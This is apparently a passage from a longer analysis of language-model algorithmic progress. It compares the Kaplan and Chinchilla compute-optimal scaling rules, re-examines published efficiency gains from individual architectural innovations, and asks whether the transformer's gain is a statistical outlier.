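Compute-optimal scaling changes how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data, while leaving the network design the same. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so the same budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Estimates of the gain from a better division range from 1.25× to 46×. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about the models developers would otherwise have trained.

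### Two rules for the same budget

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that extra compute should go mainly into larger models:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, roughly $C^{0.5}$, where $C$ is training compute. With ten times as much compute, this rule makes each about 3.2 times as large, while the 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues makes the model 5.4 times as large and the training text 1.9 times as long. The two rules recommend similar models at around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and increasingly different ones as budgets grow, so the gain from switching to the 2022 rule depends on scale.

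Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored more than seven points higher on a broad knowledge test. This is good evidence that the newer way of dividing compute between parameters and tokens is better. But the test compared performance at fixed compute, so converting the result into a compute-equivalent gain requires a scaling law.

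### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs on two text collections to trace the source of the disagreement. They started with a procedure close to the one from 2020 and corrected it in stages.

| Procedure | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb |
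|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 original | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned batch size and learning rate, without lowering the rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The right comparison for the first row is 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured before their batch-size adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

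The final layer converts a network's output into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. The omission hardly matters for large models, but it excludes up to 90% of the compute of the smallest models in the experiment. This made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was at least as long as the whole optimal training run. Those models needed extra text to get past warmup, so the optimal amount of text seemed to grow little as compute budgets increased. The fixed batch size also hurt small models, because they received only a few hundred parameter updates.

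Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the failure to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. According to Porian and colleagues, this mismatch made little difference to the exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed the 2022 scaling law was true, left out the vocabulary parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the law they used. They also trained five tiny models, for which the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary parameters.

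Both papers identify the counting error, but Pearce and Song don't discuss warmup as a further source of error. The corrected exponent is fairly secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the 2022 guidance after varying the original analysis in several ways.

### An interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The third method fits the scaling law that Ho and colleagues later adapted for their regression, here with its floor $E$:

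$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where a small shift from data to parameters no longer helps, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Combined with $C = 6ND$, this gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and refitted the formula.

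| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 (standard error about 0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit is consistent with the other two methods and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. Its 80% interval for the exponent is about 0.05 wide, about 50 times wider than the original interval.

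The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the value being minimized so small that the search for the best coefficients stopped too soon. The same thing happened in every bootstrap resample, so the coefficients barely moved from their starting values and the resamples seemed to agree almost perfectly. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation. The paper also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at typical data sizes.

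### Working out the gain

To measure the gain, one divides a budget by the older rule, calculates the resulting loss, and asks how much compute the better rule needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues do this with a single loss formula for both rules, using the rounded 2022 coefficients. Their result is

$$M(C) = 1.85 \times 10^{-20}\, C \left(\frac{28{,}738}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{20.34}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}$$

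where $C$ is the budget spent under the older rule and $M$ is the compute-equivalent gain. The two fractions are the size term and the data term of the loss.

At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their trend budget for 2023, the older rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The size term is 0.093 and the data term is 0.433, so most of the avoidable loss comes from too little text. Raising their sum, 0.526, to the power 6.512 gives about 0.0153, and multiplying that by the leading factor of 240 gives 3.7.

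At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP the terms are 0.018 and 0.262, the factor in front is 185,000, and the gain is about 46×. (Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler power law for large budgets. It drops the size term and gives 31× here, so the full formula is the better choice.)

The rounded coefficients matter a good deal. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

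| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens | Gain, rounded 2022 fit | Gain, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 510 billion | 100 billion | 11× | 5.4× |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46× | 17× |

The refit gives smaller gains because its best division of compute uses fewer tokens per parameter, which is closer to the older rule. As with the transformer, the gain also depends on which rule's compute is held fixed. Under the rounded fit, the older rule needs 3.7 times as much compute as the better rule if the older rule gets the 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and about 7 times as much if the better rule does.

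The 46× figure is based on a training run that nobody would have done. A developer with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have had to build a model about twelve times as large as the biggest of its day and train it on less text than GPT-3 was trained on. The model would also have been extremely expensive to run. A few cheaper trial runs would probably have exposed the mistake first. Ho and colleagues stop their own comparison at PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, for a similar reason. They think it unlikely that anyone would have trained GPT-4 without a better understanding of scaling laws.

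The loss formula is also unreliable when the ratio of tokens to parameters is very low. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the lowest ratios, all below 0.4, because the formula fit them badly. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets. Under the older rule, the ratio falls below 0.4 at budgets above roughly 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and reaches 0.04 at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The lower two rows of the table are therefore extrapolations, and the true waste there could well be larger.

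*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula, when fitted only to models with one tokens-per-parameter ratio, explained on average 78% of the variation among models with other ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio, so their fit should do better within the range they covered. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas and usually predicts results for models outside the fitted range with less error than the 2022 formula alone.

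### From 4× to 1.6×

Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain earlier, and their answer fell by more than half between the preprint and the published paper.

| Version | GPT-2 scale | PaLM scale |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 1.75× | 4× |
| Published version | 1.25× | 1.6× |

The main text of the preprint rounds its range to 2–4×. Both versions describe the method in the same words, but neither explains the change or gives a confidence interval for this gain.

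The likeliest reason is the refit, which appeared a month after the preprint and shares two authors with it, Besiroglu and Erdil. A rough reconstruction supports this, but it depends on which part of the 2020 paper Ho and colleagues used. That paper contains two routes to a division of compute. The $C^{0.73}$ rule comes from a formula for models that are still improving on fresh text. A separate formula covers models trained on a limited text until they stop improving:

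$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.8} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{0.095}$$

Minimising this second formula for a fixed budget gives $N \propto C^{0.56}$, which is close to the 2022 rule. The second formula gives about 2.8 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's budget and 2.2 at PaLM's, while the $C^{0.73}$ rule gives about 0.2 and 0.08. Ho and colleagues say that GPT-3 and PaLM, with 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, were close to the ratios given by the 2020 laws. This is true only for the second formula, so they probably used it.

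With that division and the rounded 2022 coefficients, the gain is about 1.5× at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and 2.9× at PaLM's budget. With the refit, it is about 1.2× and 1.5×. These numbers don't match the published ones exactly, but the refit lowers them by about the right amount. Gundlach and colleagues get a larger gain at a smaller budget because they start from a more extreme version of the older practice and use the coefficients that the refit corrected.

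### In months of progress

Ho and colleagues' pooled halving time is 7.5 months. At that rate, a 1.6-fold gain equals about 5 months of average progress, the 2.4-fold gain from the refit about 9 or 10 months, and a 3.7-fold gain about 14 months. Over the 90% interval for the halving time, the 3.7-fold gain could equal anything from 3 months to three and a half years of progress.

All of these central figures for compute-optimal scaling are below the transformer's 9.6-fold gain in the regression. Compute-optimal scaling would look like an outlier only if developers had really been missing out on the 46× gain.

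### Whether anyone followed the older rule

The new rule yields a real gain only if developers were making the mistake it corrects. Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models it is unclear how developers divided compute between parameters and data, so their calculation isn't causal evidence. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also links the rule to GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most large models of the period were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size, which fits the 2020 rule's advice to spend extra compute on parameters.

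But developers didn't make their models nearly as large as the $C^{0.73}$ rule prescribed. The next table compares four real models with those the rule would have prescribed for the same compute. The gains are calculated from the refit and are rough, because the models had different training texts and vocabularies.

| Model | Tokens per parameter, actual | Tokens per parameter, 2020 rule | Gain available, actual model | Gain available, 2020 rule |
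|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.6× | 5.4× |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.16 | 2.0× | 6.2× |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 0.13 | 3.0× | 7.3× |
| PaLM | 1.4 | 0.08 | 1.7× | 10× |

By this calculation, the correction reduced the compute that developers of the largest models needed by a factor of about 1.6 to 3, equivalent to 5 to 12 months of progress. This is close to the estimate published by Ho and colleagues. The correction would have saved far more compute if anyone had applied the older rule literally.

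Even this may overstate the long-run gain. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient, because of hardware limits. By the standards of 2022, they may have been closer than later developers to the best division of compute between model size and data. If so, part of the 2022 gain only reversed a loss that began in 2020, and a trend line from 2012 to 2023 would show a dip and recovery rather than a jump.

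Developers have since deliberately given up some of this gain. Porian and colleagues describe a growing practice of training medium-sized models on more text than is compute-optimal, and a smaller model takes less compute to run. Under the refit, training on 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. GPT-3 needed the same multiple because it was trained on too little text.

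## The smaller innovations and what all of them add up to

Besides the transformer and compute-optimal scaling, developers have adopted many smaller changes to language models since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known ones separately, and none doubled efficiency. Their latest estimate of the combined gain from all changes, large and small, is about 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues inferred from published models.

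### Removing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and trained each variant on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant. The gain is the compute the older version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, divided by the compute the newer version needed. They used 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

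| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the curve that transforms signals inside each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Positional encoding (how the model knows the order of tokens) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Position of normalization (rescaling of signals) | After each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | Layer normalization to the simpler RMSNorm | 1.09× |
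| Learning-rate schedule | Any of three common schedules to another | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer (the rule for correcting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

Some of these numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The optimizer gain was 1.87× in the first version of the study, and both that figure and the later one come from a batch size of 64, with settings that suit SGD. Above a batch size of 128, SGD did very badly, so the gain there would be much larger. According to a study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, there would be almost no gain with a batch size of 1. Rotary encoding was designed for long and flexible contexts, but these models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

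The smallest gains also depend on small differences in loss. SwiGLU's 1.17× gain corresponds to a difference of about 0.05 at a loss of 5.3, according to the fitted scaling law for the modern transformer.

### Estimates from other papers

Gundlach and colleagues took three further gains from the literature because they are hard to test with small models or to measure with loss.

The first is mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain at 2× or less, mostly from studies that compared such networks with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Forethought objects that a constant 2× is too low and cites two scaling studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other 20× at only 10<sup>20</sup>. Although these estimates differ considerably,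 both studies suggest that mixture-of-experts belongs with the scale-dependent innovations. In their revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but place them outside the period the paper covers.

For tokenizers, which split text into word pieces, they cite a finding that an inefficient one can raise training cost by 68%, so avoiding it gives a 1.68× gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this figure comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which a tokenizer built from English text handles many languages. It cites a test of GPT-2's tokenizer against a recent one that found their compression differed by 0% to 15%. That range seems a better guide to historical progress, at least since 2019, though it leaves out the earlier move from whole words to word pieces. For training data, they use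 3×, the largest difference in efficiency among most common web collections.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives larger estimates for several innovations. Its estimates are 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention (in which each token uses only some of the earlier ones), 1.7× for rotary encoding and 1.67× for layer normalization. Most of these figures come from the papers that introduced the methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that such papers generally report much larger gains than later comparisons do.

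The larger estimates are also less reliable. The 11× is the ratio of chip hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways and ran on different chips. Sanderson and colleagues consider 7× more reliable. They get 4.8× for sparse attention by multiplying a 2.4-fold saving in time per training step by a twofold saving in parameters. But halving the parameters itself shortens each step, so the calculation counts some of the saving twice.

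They also ran their own experiments with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps and measured how many steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss.

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
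| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |

FlashAttention does the same calculation while moving less data between a chip's memories. It made training 1.3 to 1.5 times faster but saved almost no FLOP. Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when people use the finished model, so a training test was unlikely to show its value.

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three methods as independent of compute because they helped at both model sizes. However, the combined gain fell by almost half when the model size roughly doubled. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished improving, but these results are poor evidence that the gain stays constant as models grow.

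The last two rows are supposed to show methods that become useful only at larger scales, but their values for the larger model contradict the published losses. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542, so neither gain can be below 1× by the stated definition.

### Why the separate gains don't multiply

The Retro transformer differs from the modern one in activation function, positional encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from these changes gives 3.55×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 1.33×. They found a similar shortfall for the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, where the separate gains multiply to 21.7× but the measured combined gain is 7.9×.

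Both the 21.7× and the 7.9× include a gain of about 6× for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. Dividing out that gain leaves the same pair of numbers as in the other comparison, for the same four refinements, so the second shortfall doesn't confirm the first.

Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. They compare an ablation to putting a *Model T* engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a *Model T*. Suppose two new parts each improve efficiency by 1.1× when added alone to an old design, but by 1.5× together. Removing either part from the finished design then reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.5/1.1, or 1.36. Multiplying the two losses gives 1.86×, which is more than the true 1.5×, while multiplying the two separate gains gives only 1.21×. If this explanation is right, ablations overstate the total because they start from the finished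 design, and adding each part separately to the old design would understate it.

Sanderson and colleagues did add parts one by one, and their gains come close to multiplying. For the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain is 3.48×. For the larger one, the figures are 1.92× and 1.80×. Sanderson and colleagues tested different parts in a different baseline, so their results don't refute those of Gundlach and colleagues, but they show no sign of a strong interaction.

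Part of the shortfall may also come from how the gains were measured. The separate gains come from the training curves of single models, while the 1.33× comes from scaling laws fitted to whole families of models. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training curves give 2.7× for the modern transformer over the Retro one. That is much closer to 3.55× and reduces the implied interaction from 2.7-fold to about 1.3-fold. Small gains plausibly combine badly, but how badly is uncertain.

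### From 76-fold to 3,360-fold

At small scale, the gains don't come near 22,000×. Multiplying the measured 7.9× by 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers gives about 76×. (The same calculation in the first version starts from 6.28× and gives 60×.)

Gundlach and colleagues therefore extrapolate the two scale-dependent gains to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the compute budget their trend gives for 2023. Their reconstruction leaves out data and tokenizers. Its factor of 2.6 for smaller innovations matches the product of 1.3× for the four refinements, corrected for interaction, and 2× for mixture-of-experts.

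| Component | November 2025 version | Revision | Share of logarithmic gain, revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725× | 352× | 72% |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 3.7× | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller innovations | 2.6× | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× | 100% |

The transformer and compute-optimal scaling together account for 88% of the gain, counted in doublings. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues submitted to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML still gives the older total of 6,930×.

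In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the other team, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent innovations. If the gain is counted in doublings, though, Sanderson and colleagues' estimates imply 86% to 89%. This is very close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, but partly by coincidence, because Sanderson and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent and leave out compute-optimal scaling.

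The total also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. For a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts, the fitted curves give an efficiency gain of about 730× if an LSTM's compute is fixed at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and about 7,200× if the transformer's is. The published 3,360× lies between the two.

Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000× figure for 2014 to 2023. The reconstruction covers a different period, but it counts no innovation from before 2014, which makes the mismatch less important. Spread over nine years, 3,360× is a halving time of about 9.2 months, compared with 7.5 months for 22,000×. The regression's interval for the halving time is 1.7 to 22.5 months. The two results therefore agree within error, but the interval is so wide that almost any total between about 30× and many billions would too.

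For 2025, the first version extrapolates to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and estimates a total efficiency gain of 21,400×, with 91% from the two large innovations. Developers with small budgets would have seen far less progress, though how much less is unclear. For budgets around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* takes a total of 155× from the first version, but that version's discussion gives 20×.

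### A quarter more or less

The reconstruction depends mainly on the difference between two scaling exponents, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues make that difference 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. With another way of anchoring the curves, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×.

Changing only the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065 in either direction approximately reproduces both ranges. The result depends on the anchor, the point at which the curve stays fixed while its slope changes. Anchoring the curve at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, near the scale of the experiment, gives about 510× to 33,000×. Holding the formula's leading coefficient fixed instead gives about 20× to 1.7 million×, but this anchors the curve at one FLOP, so changing the slope moves it well away from the measured losses. The narrower range is therefore more credible.

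Even in the narrower range, the high end is 74 times the low end. Expressed as halving times over nine years, the same range is 7 to 12 months, which looks much smaller. The transformer's share varies less than the total. If the other gains stay the same, it accounts for about 64% of the doublings at the low end and 78% at the high end. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that the transformer contributed most of the listed progress than to any particular total.

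The 25% is a chosen change rather than an estimate of the error, so this isn't a confidence interval. Better tuning of large LSTMs could plausibly change the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065, which is only about a tenth of its value.

### The same models against different baselines

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year on a growing budget. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to a dense transformer.

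With a third baseline, a transformer scaled by the 2020 rule, the rate isn't constant. The gain from compute-optimal scaling over this baseline is about 1.5× at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, where the two rules give different model sizes. It shrinks to almost nothing at 10<sup>19</sup>, where the sizes match, and reaches 3.7× at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The developer's models would seem to lose efficiency at first and then gain it faster and faster.

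Each of these rates is correct for a different question. The LSTM is the right baseline for estimating how much more compute developers would need today if nobody had invented the transformer. To predict whether next year's design will do more with the same compute, one has to compare it with this year's design. The measured gain against an old algorithm can be 63% a year even if each new design does no more with the same compute than the previous year's. A forecast that uses a historical rate therefore also has to assume the growth in compute that produced it.

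A yearly regression like Ho and colleagues' has no single reference algorithm, so its result is hard to compare with either rate. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepts much of this argument and calls almost all existing estimates, including Ho's own, misleading because they ignore scale dependence and the contribution of better data. But Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that, since they grow only when compute does.

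### What could fill the remaining gap

The revised total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenizers and a long tail of innovations they didn't test may explain the gap. In the first version the gap was only 3.2×, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* found suspiciously small because the list of innovations leaves out the methods that made long contexts practical. The larger gap in the revision leaves more room for the contribution of those methods.

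Better data could account for a factor of three, according to the estimate from web collections. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates a similar gain of 2× to 4× from data quality between GPT-2 and its recent replications, holding the amount of data fixed. Gundlach adds that using data better, by avoiding needless repetition and choosing the right amount, may have mattered more than the text itself. But better data may have done little to reduce loss on standard test texts, which is the basis of the 22,000× figure.

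The same post offers some direct evidence of missing innovations by comparing the reconstruction with the NanoGPT speedrun for 2019 to 2023. The predicted gain from the listed innovations is 2.85× for those years, while the speedrun implies 6.77×, or 2.4 times as much. Gundlach thinks it likely that the paper missed some innovations, but also suspects that contestants exploited features of the benchmark and found tricks that don't work in larger models. The 6.77× is itself an estimate, which assumes that all the progress since 2019, including what contestants achieved after 2024, came at an even pace.

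Patel and Han's gain of 3.7× from six years of better model recipes is well above the 1.33× for the four refinements, but their recipes cover more changes, including newer optimizers, and run to 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess of somewhat less than 10× since 2018 for changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and its correct scaling. This combines about 3× for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied and 2× for tricks they didn't. Gains from better data, long-context methods and hardware-specific optimizations would be additional. An earlier version of the post guessed only 3× to 5×, and its author raised the figure after commenters objected. One commenter listed 15 methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave out. One of that paper's authors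 replied that most progress of this kind falls outside the period it covers, which ends in mid-2023.

Unpublished methods are harder to assess. Companies may have used them for years before anyone described them, but the regression mostly covers models with published designs, so unpublished methods can explain only a little of its 22,000× gain.

Many tiny improvements could account for a 6.5× gain without any secret techniques. About 20 independent improvements of 10% each would be enough, and an ablation study that tests half a dozen famous changes would miss nearly all of them. If such improvements interact as strongly as the four refinements seem to, it would take many more.

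Together, the proposed explanations would more than close the gap. Counting a 3× gain from data, a 7× gain from mixture-of-experts instead of 2×, and the speedrun's missing factor of 2.4 would multiply the total by about 25, to almost four times 22,000×. Since the total is uncertain by more than the whole gap, this accounting can't show which explanation is right, or whether there is a gap to explain.

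## Ordinary draws or outliers, and what so few data can show

The transformer has the largest gain among the innovations researchers have compared at small scale. Whether it is an outlier depends on the estimate. A gain of 352× is hard to explain as an ordinary draw, while 9.6× is unremarkable if large gains are fairly common. The data contain too few large gains to show how common they are. Compute-optimal scaling looks ordinary at 1.6× and borderline at 3.7×.

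### The gains on one scale

The table puts the two candidates next to nine smaller innovations, with gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured or took from the literature.

| Innovation | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | 1.05× (upper limit) | 0.07 |
| RMSNorm | 1.09× | 0.12 |
| SwiGLU | 1.17× | 0.23 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.44× | 0.53 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× | 0.74 |
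| Tokenizers | 1.68× | 0.75 |
| Normalization before each block | 1.87× | 0.90 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2× | 1.00 |
| Training data | 3× | 1.58 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 1.6× or 3.7× | 0.68 or 1.89 |
| Transformer | 9.6× or 352× | 3.26 or 8.46 |

The nine smaller innovations have a median gain of 1.67×, and the middle five range from 1.17× to 1.87×. Measured in doublings, the nine gains have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.49.

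The next table shows how many standard deviations each candidate lies above the mean. These distances, and the probabilities based on them, are illustrative calculations, not published results. The last column uses two estimates from Sanderson and colleagues, which raise mixture-of-experts to 7× and add sparse attention at 4.8×.

| Candidate | Distance, nine smaller innovations | Distance, with the two larger estimates |
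|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal scaling, 1.6× | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Compute-optimal scaling, 3.7× | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Transformer, 9.6× | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Transformer, 352× | 16.1 | 8.0 |

The transformer's 9.6× gain is 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, but nine values determine the spread poorly, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.93 doublings. If doublings followed a normal distribution with exactly the measured mean and spread, a gain of 9.6× or more would have a probability of about 1 in 25 million. Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the spread, gives about 1 in 2,000. People also single out the transformer because its gain is so large, so a fairer measure is the probability that the largest of eleven innovations would reach 9.6×, which is about 1 in 190. If the comparison includes the two larger estimates, the probability for a single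 innovation is already about 2%.

All of these probabilities assume a thin tail on the logarithmic scale. Suppose instead that gains follow a power law starting at 1, so that doublings follow an exponential distribution. One can then test the largest gain without knowing how steep the power law is. If the largest of $n$ innovations accounts for a share $s$ of all the doublings, and $s$ is at least one half, the probability of a share that large is

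$$n\,(1-s)^{n-1}$$

Smaller shares need minor corrections. If the transformer's gain is 9.6× and that of compute-optimal scaling is 1.6×, the transformer accounts for 33% of the doublings in the first table, and the probability is about 20%. If the gains are 352× and 3.7×, the transformer's share is 52% and the probability is 0.7%. With a heavy tail, the lower estimate for the transformer is therefore unsurprising, but the higher one is still surprising.

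### Small and large compute budgets

The 352× figure is for a budget of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, while most of the smaller gains come from models trained with about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. A fair comparison would use the same scale for every innovation.

At small scale, the transformer can be compared with the smaller innovations without extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues used the same loss of 5.3 for the transformer and for their ablations. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9×, which is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean of the smaller innovations. The Retro transformer's gain of about 6× is 4.0 standard deviations above that mean. The transformer is still far above the other innovations in this comparison, although by much less than the 16 standard deviations for the extrapolated gain of 352×.

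At large scale, the comparison requires estimates of how the other gains change with scale. The gain from the refinements that separate the modern transformer from the Retro version seems to stay roughly constant. The gain from mixture-of-experts may not. Forethought cites two estimates of it, and the higher, 20×, would exceed the regression's estimate for the transformer. If mixture-of-experts gives 7× and sparse attention 4.8×, the probability of a 352-fold transformer gain under the power law rises from 0.7% to about 3%.

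The transformer looks even less unusual in Sanderson and colleagues' own list. They estimate its gain at 20× to 50×, but their estimates for other innovations are also larger. At 20×, the transformer lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of mixture-of-experts, sparse attention, rotary encoding and layer normalization. With only four innovations for comparison, a new draw would fall at least that far above the mean about 5% of the time.

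### Whole designs and single parts

Each ablation replaced a single component, but the transformer combined several changes. It dropped recurrence, ran multiple attention operations in parallel, and added shortcut connections, layer normalization and a signal for each token's position. Some of these ideas already existed.

Counting the original transformer's package of changes as one innovation makes a large gain more likely. About five innovations of the average size in the list of nine could together account for a 9.6-fold gain, while a 352-fold gain would take about thirteen. Nobody has measured the transformer's parts in a way that would show which description is better. The parts are also hard to separate, since a network without recurrence needs some other way to represent word order.

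One can instead combine the later refinements and compare their joint gain with the transformer's. The four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues reverted together have a combined gain of 1.33×, or 2.7× if one uses individual training curves. The step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer is still larger, at about 6×. Grouping the refinements therefore weakens the case that the transformer is an outlier, but does not eliminate it.

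Dividing progress more finely has the opposite effect. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements to a training run of about three minutes, with rough estimates of the time each saved. The savings range from half a second to four seconds, with a median of 1.5 seconds. SwiGLU's 1.17× gain would lie more than 20 standard deviations above the mean of these improvements. The savings are in time rather than FLOP, and some come from engineering. Still, an innovation that looks small among famous ones can look very large when the list includes minor adjustments.

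### Other innovations or years of progress

A gain that is large compared with other innovations may still be small compared with the trend. At the pace in Ho and colleagues' study, the 9.6-fold gain represents about two years of progress. At 10× a year, Ho's later best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, it represents about one year. The 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year gives a range from seven months to a little over three years.

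Ho also doubts that design changes alone explain so high a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between them. Better training data probably account for part of that difference. If so, the yearly rate includes more than algorithmic gains and makes any single design look less important than it was.

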